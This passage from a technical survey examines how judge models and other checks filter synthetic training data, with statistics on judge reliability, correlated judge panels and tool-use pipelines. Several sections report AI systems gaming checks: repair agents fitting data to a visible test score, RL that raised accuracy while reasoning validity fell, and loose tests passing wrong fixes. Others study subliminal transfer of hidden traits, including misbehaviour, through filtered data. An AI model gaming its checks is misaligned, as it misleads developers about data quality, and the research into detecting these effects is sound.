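Those results come from data in which every trace was wrong, whereas a filter leaves some flawed traces among many sound ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of swapped traces in a smaller data set. Accuracy fell when they swapped a few traces and recovered only as the share grew large. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. If this holds elsewhere, accuracy may be lowest when a filter lets through a small share of flawed traces.

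Swapping traces did hurt accuracy on the synthetic word problems of Puduppully and colleagues. After training on swapped traces, their student model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. On problems longer than those it had trained on, it did little better than a model that always answers zero. It is not clear why the maze results were so different. The maze traces often run to thousands of tokens, which may give a model useful room for calculation regardless of their content.

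Puduppully and colleagues also damaged traces more gradually, by scrambling the words in the first part of each one and leaving the rest intact.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 15.0% |
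| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

Light scrambling did not lower the student's answer accuracy, although it made every trace the student wrote invalid. Scrambling 30% of the sentences lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points across the training range but by 30 points on problems with 23 operations. A developer who tested the student only on problems in the training range would hardly notice the damage.

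### When the goal is sound reasoning

Like most flawed examples that pass an answer match, the faulty tank trace has a right answer and wrong steps. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this combination in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. They wrote short traces by rule for questions about a given text. Each trace named the type of question and then quoted the relevant facts. In the corrupted version, both steps were wrong but the final answer was right. They used rules rather than a judge model so that a judge's mistakes could not affect the result.

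| Question set | Student | Right answers, correct traces | Right answers, wrong traces | Right question type, correct traces | Right question type, wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (events in time) | Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% | 45.6% | 39.1% | 18.8% |
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 52.9% | 63.9% | 47.1% | 20.4% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 79.3% | 60.0% | 21.6% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.7% | 28.9% | 59.9% | 20.0% |
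| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 20.3% | 60.4% | 6.9% |
| bAbI (simple deduction) | Llama-3.2-1B | 94.4% | 86.2% | 61.7% | 3.5% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 94.4% | 95.2% | 60.6% | 17.8% |

Training on wrong traces raised answer accuracy in three cases and lowered it in four. The accuracy of the student's classification step fell sharply in all seven, as expected from a model that copies its training data. In one example, a Llama student was asked where a man worked while he was at a certain university. It quoted an irrelevant fact about an air force college, then gave the right employer.

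In five of the seven cases, a student trained on answers alone did better than one trained on correct traces. These questions evidently needed little written reasoning, so wrong steps could do little harm. The results may not apply to problems that a model can solve only by working through them.

A model trained on correct traces can still produce invalid ones after further training. Valmeekam and colleagues continued training their maze models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final path. On the second maze type, the share of mazes solved by the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the first type, accuracy also rose but validity stayed near 98%, so the decline is not inevitable. Checking only the final answers would show the accuracy gains on both types but miss the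 drop in validity on the second.

Students also pick up habits that are not errors. In one of their experiments, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces that computed every quantity in the problem, needed or not. On problems with 15 operations, the student added an average of 2.5 unnecessary steps, and only 40% of its traces had none, compared with 99.9% when the training traces were concise. A judge that prefers longer answers could therefore lead a student to pad its reasoning, even if every trace the judge accepts is valid.

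### When the goal is reliable behaviour

Errors in training data can teach an agent to take the wrong action. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) added errors to a set of about 40,000 examples of a model calling software tools, so that 42% had at least one. The errors included changed argument values, missing arguments, wrong function names and replaced user requests.

About 39% of the individual changes either swapped a value for another of the same type or replaced the request with a different one, and a schema check would miss these changes.

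The student, Qwen2-1.5B, trained on at most 16,000 examples each time.

| Training data | Accuracy on similar requests | Accuracy on a separate public benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the damaged set | 70.5% | 55.2% |
| Clean reference set | 81.7% | 60.2% |
| Damaged set after repair by AI agents | 80.8–82.0% | 57.3–59.4% |

The errors account for only part of the 11-point gap, because the researchers also removed duplicates from the clean set and balanced its categories. A gap of this size would still affect how often an agent completes its tasks. If a task needs five calls and each succeeds independently at these rates, the agent completes 36% of tasks after training on the clean data and 17% after training on the damaged data.

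Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each repaired the training set over several rounds. The models received the student's test score after each round, but no information about which examples were damaged. The scores may have helped them fit the data to that test, since their results on a separate, hidden benchmark stayed below the clean reference. Repair can also go wrong. In one run, the student trained on Kimi K3's first version scored 65.9%, lower than the random sample, before later versions reached 82.0%.

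### Traits that leave no visible sign

A student can acquire a trait of the generator from examples that show no sign of it, an effect called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a generator to love owls and had it write number sequences. A student fine-tuned on these sequences chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also found that generators trained to misbehave passed on some of this behaviour through numbers.

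*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem from the original study that helps explain this. If the generator and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the generator moves the student's weights towards the generator's.

Let d be the small difference between the generator's weights and the student's, and let J be the matrix that turns small changes in weights into changes in output. The two outputs then differ by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference, a step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this change and d is:

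d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the generator, whatever the text is about. If the models have different starting weights, d is no longer small and the argument fails. The theorem does not show how much of a trait the student will acquire. It also does not directly cover a generator whose trait comes only from a prompt, because the prompt leaves its weights unchanged.

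Gisler and colleagues tested whether the wording of ordinary sentences can carry a trait. "After 8 minutes, 20 litres remain" and "the tank still holds 20 litres after 8 minutes" mean the same thing, so a judge would accept either, but a generator's choice between them may depend on its prompt. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. GPT-4o mini scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95 out of 1. A keyword filter removed references to the animal. GPT-5 mini then checked samples from the dolphin and eagle sets and rejected about 2%.

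The student was another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 paraphrases. The table compares it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a generator that had no such prompt.

| Animal | Increase in how often the student named it |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) |
| Elephant | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.1 points |

The effect persisted when the sentences contradicted the trait. In one test, a generator prompted to love dolphins paraphrased insults to them. The student trained on these paraphrases named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the comparison model did. The increase for eagles was 12.8 points.

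Nobody checked the paraphrases systematically, so small differences in meaning may remain. The generator and student were copies of the same model, and only animal preferences were tested. The study is still good evidence that a strict content filter can pass data that changes a student in ways the developer did not intend.

### How fragile the effect is

Subliminal learning may depend heavily on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, using number sequences. LoRA is a common method that freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices, whose size is set by the rank. The effect was strongest at middle ranks, weaker at very low and very high ranks, and absent when they trained all the weights.

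The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. At rank 32 and with the same system prompt as in training, a student trained on numbers from a generator with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9%. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%.

These results do not contradict the theorem, which covers only the direction of one small step, not behaviour after many. But they suggest that the trait may fade in ordinary use. Gisler and colleagues trained their students through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method, so it is unclear whether the paraphrase result also depends on LoRA.

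Reading more examples would not help a developer find such a trait, but testing the generator directly might, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. That requires knowing what to test for. Egan and colleagues propose a method for unknown traits, which trains copies of one base model on several different data sets from the same generator and compares the changes in their weights. Skills should vary between data sets, whereas a trait of the generator should appear in all of them. The estimated direction of the trait is:

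û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Here Δ̄ is the average change in weights, and S measures how the changes vary between data sets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the directions that vary most. The developer then strengthens the remaining direction and reads what the model writes. In tests with animal preferences, the model began to mention the animal in answers about other subjects. The method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result.

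### A judge's preference passed on through scores

A judge can influence a student without writing any of its training text. Preference leakage suggests this, because a judge that only selects answers can pass on some of its preferences. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether scores alone can transfer a hidden preference unrelated to the task.

The student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, prompted or fine-tuned to favour one animal. It scored each list by the log probability it gave that list, and training compared the scores of eight attempts at each prompt. The researchers paired each run with one that differed only in which animal the judge favoured. After 80 steps, they measured how far the two students' preferences had diverged.

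Transfer was established in 17 of 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two others were excluded because the student produced too few valid lists. The effects were small. In those 17, the odds of one animal's name over the other's differed between the paired students by a factor of about 1.02 to 1.18.

The students' answers barely changed. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve settings and found a shift towards the judge's animal in two, by less than one percentage point each. After correction for the number of tests, both shifts could easily be due to chance.

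A further experiment makes it fairly clear that the scores transmitted the preference. In two settings, the researchers split the reward into the part the two judges shared and the part that differed between them. Students trained with only the shared part still learned the format and changed as much overall, but they no longer picked up the preference. The differences came from accidental features of the lists. Judges favoured numbers of a certain size and invented words that shared letters with their animal's name.

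Kim and Choi also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. They found a shift at the end of training in six of twelve settings, but in two of those six the students moved away from the judge's preference. The choices implied by the students' answer probabilities shifted by at most about one percentage point.

An ordinary judge writes a rating instead of reporting a probability, and many of its ratings would be ties, so they would probably carry less information. In two settings, however, transfer still occurred when Kim and Choi replaced the scores with ranks from first to eighth. A filter that only accepts or rejects would carry even less information, but they did not test one. They tested judges from the other model family in 46 settings and larger judges in 16, and did not establish transfer in any of them. Using a judge built on a different model from the student therefore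 seems a sensible precaution, though effects too small to detect may remain.

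## Measuring how far one judge or several can be trusted

To find out how many flawed examples a filter accepts, a developer has to compare some of its verdicts with reliable labels. Many developers instead publish a single agreement rate, sometimes between two judge models. Others use several judges and treat a unanimous vote as almost certainly correct. Either practice can make a filter look safer than it is.

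### What an agreement rate leaves open

Two judges with the same accuracy can filter data very differently. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) edited agent transcripts so that 16 broke a rubric on harmful requests and 16 satisfied it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 correctly, or 81%. But Opus accepted five of the transcripts that broke the rubric and rejected one that satisfied it, while Gemini accepted two and rejected four.

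Suppose 70% of 1,000 candidates are sound. A filter with Opus's error rates would keep 750 candidates, 12.5% of them flawed. A filter with Gemini's error rates would keep 563, but only 7% of them would be flawed. These error rates are rough because they come from 16 transcripts of each kind, but the example shows that two judges with the same 81% accuracy can differ in how much data they keep and how much of it is flawed.

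Agreement between two judges reveals even less. *From Procedures to Permissions* reports 91% agreement between GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, measured without human labels. That figure would be the same if a third of the traces both accepted contained an error neither model can detect. Some agreement also comes from chance. GLM-5.2 accepted 65% of all traces, and two judges that each accepted 65% at random would agree about 55% of the time.

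The same paper has better evidence that the filter was useful. Student models trained on the traces GLM-5.2 selected did better than students trained on a random selection. However, this result can't show how many flawed traces remained.

Even agreement with human experts can mislead if the experts checked only some of the records. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon data set of 12,726 generated product descriptions. Each comes with a claim about the product, such as "colour: silver", and a label for whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Seven models with three prompts each voted on every label. A record was accepted automatically if the majority vote matched the label that the generator had intended. Experts decided the other 1,416.

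The reported agreement between the majority vote and the experts is 95.0%, but this counts all 11,310 automatically accepted records as agreements. In the 1,416 cases that experts decided, the majority was right 786 times (56%), the generator's label 470 times, and neither 160 times. Because these were the disputed cases, 56% underestimates the majority's accuracy on the whole data set. Estimating that accuracy requires an independent check of the accepted records, which Scarinci and colleagues carried out.

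### Auditing the accepted records

The most direct way to measure the residual error share is to draw a random sample of accepted records, have qualified people check them, and count the flawed ones. If 24 of 200 are flawed, the estimate is 12%. The usual 95% margin is:

±1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) = ±4.5 percentage points

The true share is therefore probably between 7.5% and 16.5%. The calculation doesn't require the judge's error rates or the share of sound candidates. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many records. If the reviewers find no flaws in 200 records, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5%.

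An audit's accuracy depends on its reviewers. If they wrongly flag 5% of the sound records in this sample, they will add about nine false flags, and the estimate will rise from 12% to 16%. A judge model is a risky substitute for an expert, as the audit by Rao and colleagues showed. An audit of accepted records also can't measure how many sound records the filter rejected. Measuring that requires a second sample, drawn from the rejects.

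In the SynthAVE audit, one expert checked 400 automatically accepted records. The 21 votes had been unanimous for 100 of them and split for the other 300. The expert overturned 12 labels, or 3.0%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 4.7%. All 12 were on split-vote records, where the error rate was 4.0%.

The raw error rate of 3.0% is slightly too high because unanimous records, in which the expert found no errors, made up only a quarter of the sample but about 40% of all accepted records. After weighting, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the accepted records are wrong and that 97.9% of the labels in the finished data set are correct. The expert was unsure about six further records, and counting those as errors would raise the raw rate to 4.5%. Finding no errors in 100 unanimous records is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3% for such records.

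### Correcting a judge's acceptance rate

An audit covers one batch of data. For later batches, a developer may want to estimate the share of sound candidates from the judge's verdicts alone. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method for making this kind of estimate with screening tests that sometimes miss a disease or detect it in healthy people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to judge models.

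In the notation of the residual error formula, the judge's overall acceptance rate p equals as + (1 − a)f, where a is the sound share of the candidates, and s and f are the judge's acceptance rates for sound and flawed ones. Solving for a gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

a = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge accepts 75.5% of a batch, and tests have shown that it accepts 95% of sound items and 30% of flawed ones. The correction gives (0.755 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.70, so 70% of the items in the batch are sound. The residual error formula then shows that 12% of the accepted items are flawed.

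Without the correction, a developer might take the acceptance rate as a measure of the generator's quality. This judge's acceptance rate is fairly close to the true share of sound candidates when most are sound, but if only 20% were sound, it would accept 43%. The acceptance rate is too high when fewer than 86% of the candidates are sound, and too low when more than 86% are.

The correction becomes unstable when the judge accepts sound and flawed items at similar rates. The denominator, s − f, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. An error of one percentage point in p changes the estimate by 1/J points, which is 1.5 at J = 0.65 and 10 at J = 0.1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance grows as 1/J².

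The correction can give an impossible result. If the judge in the example accepted only 25% of a batch, the corrected share of sound candidates would be −8%. With a large batch, this would mean that the assumed error rates were wrong for that data.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's average error without estimating s and f separately. People label a random sample of the same batch, and the developer subtracts the judge's average excess on that sample from its acceptance rate on the whole batch:

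a = p − average of (judge's verdict − human label)

The judge's verdict and the human label are each 1 for sound and 0 for flawed. If the judge accepts 151 of 200 sampled candidates and people find 140 sound, the judge's rate is higher by 11 out of 200, or 5.5 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from an acceptance rate of 75.5% again gives 70%.

A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The table applies the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to this example, assuming that 140 of the 200 labelled candidates are sound and that the batch is very large. The entries are 95% margins, in percentage points, around the estimate of 70%.

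| Method | Judge accepts 95% of sound, 30% of flawed | Judge accepts 60% of sound, 40% of flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.4 | ±6.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.6 | ±34 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.8 | ±8.5 |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 | ±6.2 |

Even with the better judge, the Rogan-Gladen margin is wider than the margin from the human labels alone, because the method uses the labels only to estimate s and f. It leaves out the direct evidence that 140 of 200 randomly chosen candidates were sound. Prediction-powered inference uses that evidence too. Chen and colleagues prove that its variance is always smaller than Rogan-Gladen's in large samples, provided the labelled items are a random sample of the same data.

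Lee and colleagues also compared the correction with using human labels alone. Their condition for the correction to do better implies that a judge that errs equally often on sound and flawed items can meet it only if its error rate is below about 15%. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark. A developer with a weak judge and 200 human labels may therefore get a better estimate of quality from the labels alone.

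Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labelled sample comes from a different source from the new batch. Suppose only half of the labelled items are sound, but the judge's error rates are the same as on the new batch. The judge would accept 62.5% of the labelled items, 12.5 points more than the true share, so prediction-powered inference would estimate that 63% of the candidates in the batch are sound instead of 70%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would still be 70%, because the correction depends only on s and f. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it was the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased when the share of correct items differed between the labelled sample and the new data.

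### Error rates measured on other data

The Rogan-Gladen correction also fails when a judge's error rates change with the generator, as in the case Gupta and Joshi cite. Suppose a developer switches to a generator that makes subtler mistakes, which raises the judge's false acceptance rate from 30% to 60%. Only half of the new candidates are sound, and the judge still accepts 95% of those.

The judge now accepts 77.5% of the candidates, up from 75.5%, so the new generator looks slightly better. Correcting for the judge's old error rates gives an estimate that 73% of candidates are sound and 10% of accepted records are flawed. In fact, 39% of accepted records are flawed. An audit of 200 accepted records would reveal the problem, because about 77 of them would be flawed.

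Fiedler found a comparable failure with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Mistral's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's raw verdicts wrongly put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

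A shared correction can give a wrong result even when the judge's error rates for two models look similar. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models were practically equal, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model did better. It gave nearly the right answer for mathematics and the right direction for biology, although it estimated Gemma's lead in biology at 14.9 points.

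A developer should therefore measure error rates on the data that the filter will judge, separately for each generator and, where possible, for easy and hard problems. Public benchmark scores can help the developer choose a judge, but they can't replace these measurements.

### Stress tests with altered examples

Developers can test for some of a judge's weaknesses without waiting for errors to occur naturally. The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND, generates altered versions of existing examples and checks how the judge reacts. The table shows its main tests applied to the sound tank trace, 5 × 8 = 40 and 60 − 40 = 20.

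| Test | Change to the trace | Correct reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | 40 becomes 30 in both steps | Reject |
| Layout | Extra blank lines and indentation | Same verdict |
| Paraphrase | The same steps in different words | Same verdict |
| Length | A longer or shorter explanation of the same steps | Same verdict |
| Repetition | None | Same verdict |

Flipping labels produces examples with known errors, so a developer can estimate the false acceptance rate without first searching for errors. The estimate may be too low, because planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones.

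Dev and colleagues ran the harness on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, testing them as graders rather than data filters. For the agent transcripts, they replaced Sonnet with Opus 4.5 because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its own reasoning. On a benchmark about misuse risks, the judges were right on an average of only 50% of label flips. No judge was reliable on every test, and Llama, the cheapest, was often the best.

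Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrases do, but their evidence is mixed. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges matched the expected score 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes and 60% after paraphrasing. They matched it only 38% of the time when the essay was unchanged, so layout can't explain most of the misses. On the misuse benchmark, they matched more often after layout changes (73% to 83%) than after paraphrasing (58%). Each benchmark supplied only 10 to 16 items, so differences of this size could also be due to chance.

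The altered examples need checking too. GPT-4o mini wrote those for the text benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and human reviewers could then accept, edit or reject each one. They changed none of the short texts, but 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that were supposed to break the rubric. Without those edits, a judge that correctly accepted a harmless transcript would have appeared to miss a violation.

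### How many independent votes a panel contains

Using several judges seems an obvious remedy for the mistakes of one. If judges are right more often than wrong and their errors are independent, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows. But judge models tend to make the same mistakes, and each extra vote then adds less information. The Kish formula, from survey statistics, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

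effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same items.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges were worth about 2.0, and at this correlation an unlimited number would be worth no more than 2.6.

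All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for Qwen3-32B, the best single judge. On three other tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But identifying the best judge requires labelled data, so a developer without any might still prefer a panel to a judge chosen blindly.

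Disagreement among people doesn't explain most of the correlation between the judges' errors. People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, and Kohli deliberately included contested ones, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers that differ from the human majority. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. On RewardBench, where each question has one answer known to be better, it was worth 2.0 votes even though its majority was right 92.7% of the time.

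Choosing judges from different developers reduced shared errors only slightly. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different developers. Mixed panels do also show less self-preference. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy gained only 0.2 points.

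The SynthAVE results are more favourable to panels. The 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes, similar to Kohli's panel, but no single combination beat the majority. Changing the model helped more than changing the prompt. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%. The comparison with single judges somewhat favours the panel, because a label the majority approved usually became the final label. A judge that correctly disagreed with the majority on those records would have been counted as wrong.

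### Requiring every judge to agree

A data filter can use a stricter rule than a majority vote and keep only examples that every judge accepts. Suppose two judges each accept 30% of flawed items. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%. If their verdicts on flawed items have a correlation of r, the share becomes:

f² + r·f(1 − f)

With r = 0.39 this is 0.09 + 0.39 × 0.21, or about 17%. The table gives the resulting data quality if each judge also accepts 95% of sound items and the same correlation applies to those.

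| Filter | Flawed items accepted | Sound items accepted | Flawed share of accepted data, 70% sound candidates | Flawed share of accepted data, 20% sound candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 95% | 12% | 56% |
| Both judges, independent errors | 9% | 90% | 4% | 29% |
| Both judges, correlation 0.39 | 17% | 92% | 7% | 43% |

A second judge is therefore worth having even when its errors overlap with the first judge's, but it removes far fewer flawed examples than it would if their errors were independent. The correlation of 0.39 is also only a proxy, because Kohli measured it across all items. A developer would need the correlation among flawed examples, which could well be higher if both judges miss the same subtle errors.

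Unanimous verdicts can still be wrong. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 sentence pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on more than 99.9%. The SynthAVE audit found no errors in 100 unanimous records, perhaps because checking a product's colour against its description is easier and because the vote also had to match the generator's intended label. But only 36% of the SynthAVE records had a unanimous vote, so requiring one would have discarded nearly two thirds of the data.

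The best evidence for a unanimous filter comes from training a student model on the examples it keeps. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, had a Llama 4 model write sentence pairs, each with an intended label, and kept the pairs that a small classifier got wrong. This step probably keeps mislabelled pairs as well as hard ones, because a classifier that gives the right answer to a mislabelled pair is counted as wrong. Judge models then labelled the remaining pairs, and a pair entered the training data only if every judge agreed with the intended label.

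| Judges | Examples kept | Classifier's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 16,147 | 91.02% |
| Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B | 9,312 | 91.49% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-32B and Phi-4 | 6,438 | 92.13% |

Accuracy rose by 1.1 points while the number of examples fell by 60%. The paper describes this as accuracy "on the remaining items", which could mean that the filter also changed the test set. It probably didn't, because the 92.13% matches a result that the paper gives for the ordinary test set.

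A cleaner comparison in the same paper is between the full method with and without its judges. Removing them lowered accuracy from 92.60% to 91.68% on the same benchmark and by about two points on two harder ones. The benefit of a single judge is less clear, because a similar run with no judges reached 91.55%, above the 91.02% with one judge and about the same as with two. Differences this small may partly reflect randomness in training.

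Kazoom and colleagues also tried three much smaller judges. Accuracy again rose with each added judge, from 89.74% to 90.21% and then 90.96%, but all three did no better than Gemma 3 27B alone. Neither experiment compared the examples that all the judges accepted with a random subset of the same size from those that one judge accepted, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from cleaner labels and how much from having fewer generated examples.

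## Combining judges with execution, references and human review

A second check is most useful when it catches flaws that the first one misses. Two judge models often miss the same flaws, so developers also combine judges with other kinds of checks, such as running the output, comparing it with a source text or asking an expert. The order of the checks mainly affects how much work they take. If each check always gives the same verdict on the same example, the same data remains whatever the order, but starting with the check that takes the least work saves the most effort.

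### Format, execution and meaning

Many pipelines for tool-use data follow a pattern that Liu, Hoang and colleagues set out in *APIGen* (2024). Their examples pair a user's request with the function calls that should answer it, using 3,673 functions that a program could actually run. Each example had to pass three checks:

1. A format check discarded invalid JSON and calls with functions or arguments that did not exist.
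2. An execution check ran the remaining calls and discarded those that returned errors.
3. A judge model read the request, the available functions and the results, and decided whether the calls did what the user had asked.

In the tank problem, the format check, the execution check and the judge catch different errors. Suppose a function takes the starting volume, the loss per minute and the number of minutes, and the request gives these as 60, 5 and 8. The format check rejects a call with an invented argument, and the execution check rejects one that omits the number of minutes. A call that swaps the loss and the time passes both checks and returns the right answer, because 60 − 8 × 5 is also 20. The judge has to compare the arguments with the request to catch the swap.

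Liu and colleagues asked four generators for 40,000 examples each. The last column gives the share of the calls that ran successfully but failed the judge.

| Generator | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed the judge | Kept | Judge's rejections among calls that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 | 32% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 | 34% |
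| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 | 6% |

The published counts for Mixtral-8x7B add up to only 39,000. Execution removed the most examples for three of the four generators, but the judge rejected up to a third of the calls that ran. The true share of bad calls may be higher or lower, because the judge makes mistakes.

When Liu and colleagues put the rejected examples back into the training data, their student models scored lower on a function-calling benchmark, and the smaller model's score fell more. The students had more data this time, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the drop. This is good evidence that the rejected examples were worse than the accepted ones, but it does not show how many flawed examples passed the checks. The pipeline also used accepted examples as patterns for new ones, so a mistake that passed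 all three checks could be copied into later examples.

### When the real tools are unavailable

Later pipelines often replace the real tools with a simulation. *SimCRAFT* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this to generate plans for analysing satellite images, because running the real software for every example would have cost too much. Its mock engine checks argument types and ranges. It also rejects any call that refers to a file no earlier step has produced, or that needs near-infrared data from an image without any.

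The engine rejected 13.6% of 16,200 traces. Four experts then inspected 2,800 of the 14,003 that passed and found that 99.5% of those inspected were workable and answered the request. This result is unusually good, and it probably helped that experts had designed the 36 tools and their rules. The experts judged the workflows, which can be right even if the written reasoning behind them is wrong.

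*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to simulate every tool. A judge model tested the tools, and filtering reduced their number from 85,447 to 73,883. In one case, the judge caught a simulated tool reporting success for a period that ended before it began. When people checked 200 simulated responses, 94% were correct. At that rate, if errors are independent, all the responses in a five-call task would be correct only 73% of the time, though filtering out unreliable tools may improve this. Passing execution in such a pipeline means only that a language model accepted the call, so the check has some of the same weaknesses as a judge.

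A judge can also look for problems that execution cannot reveal. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, the judge's reasons for rejecting agent traces included incorrect or incomplete work (895 cases), unnatural traces (385) and violations of rules on protected files (129). A program that logs file access would probably find the file violations more reliably than a judge, but it could not tell whether a trace reads naturally.

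In *ToolLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to repair faulty examples before discarding any. They argue that filters tend to discard difficult examples and leave short requests and simple functions. Their pipeline first chooses the functions, then writes a request that needs them, and finally writes the calls. Rules, a parser and a model check each stage. If a check finds a fault, the generator gets a description of what was wrong and up to three more attempts.

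A model with four billion parameters scored 86.4% on a function-calling benchmark after training on 11,000 of these examples, compared with 83.1% for a model of the same size trained on 60,000 APIGen examples. This compares whole pipelines, so the repairs are only one possible reason for the difference. Repair can also let flaws through, because every retry gives the judge another chance to accept one, as in best-of-N selection.

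### What tests leave out

A test covers only the behaviour its author thought to check. If the only test for a tank function checks that it returns 20 for the inputs 60, 5 and 8, a function that always returns 20 will pass.

Tests that fail on broken code and pass after the correct fix may still accept a wrong fix. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a judge that checked for this problem in 17,861 tasks that had passed an earlier stage of validation. The judge wrote its own patches and ran them through the scoring program used in training. It rejected 30.0% of the tasks because their tests were too loose, and it rewrote the issue description for a further 16.4%. Its verdicts are more convincing than an opinion alone because each patch's reward came from running the tests.

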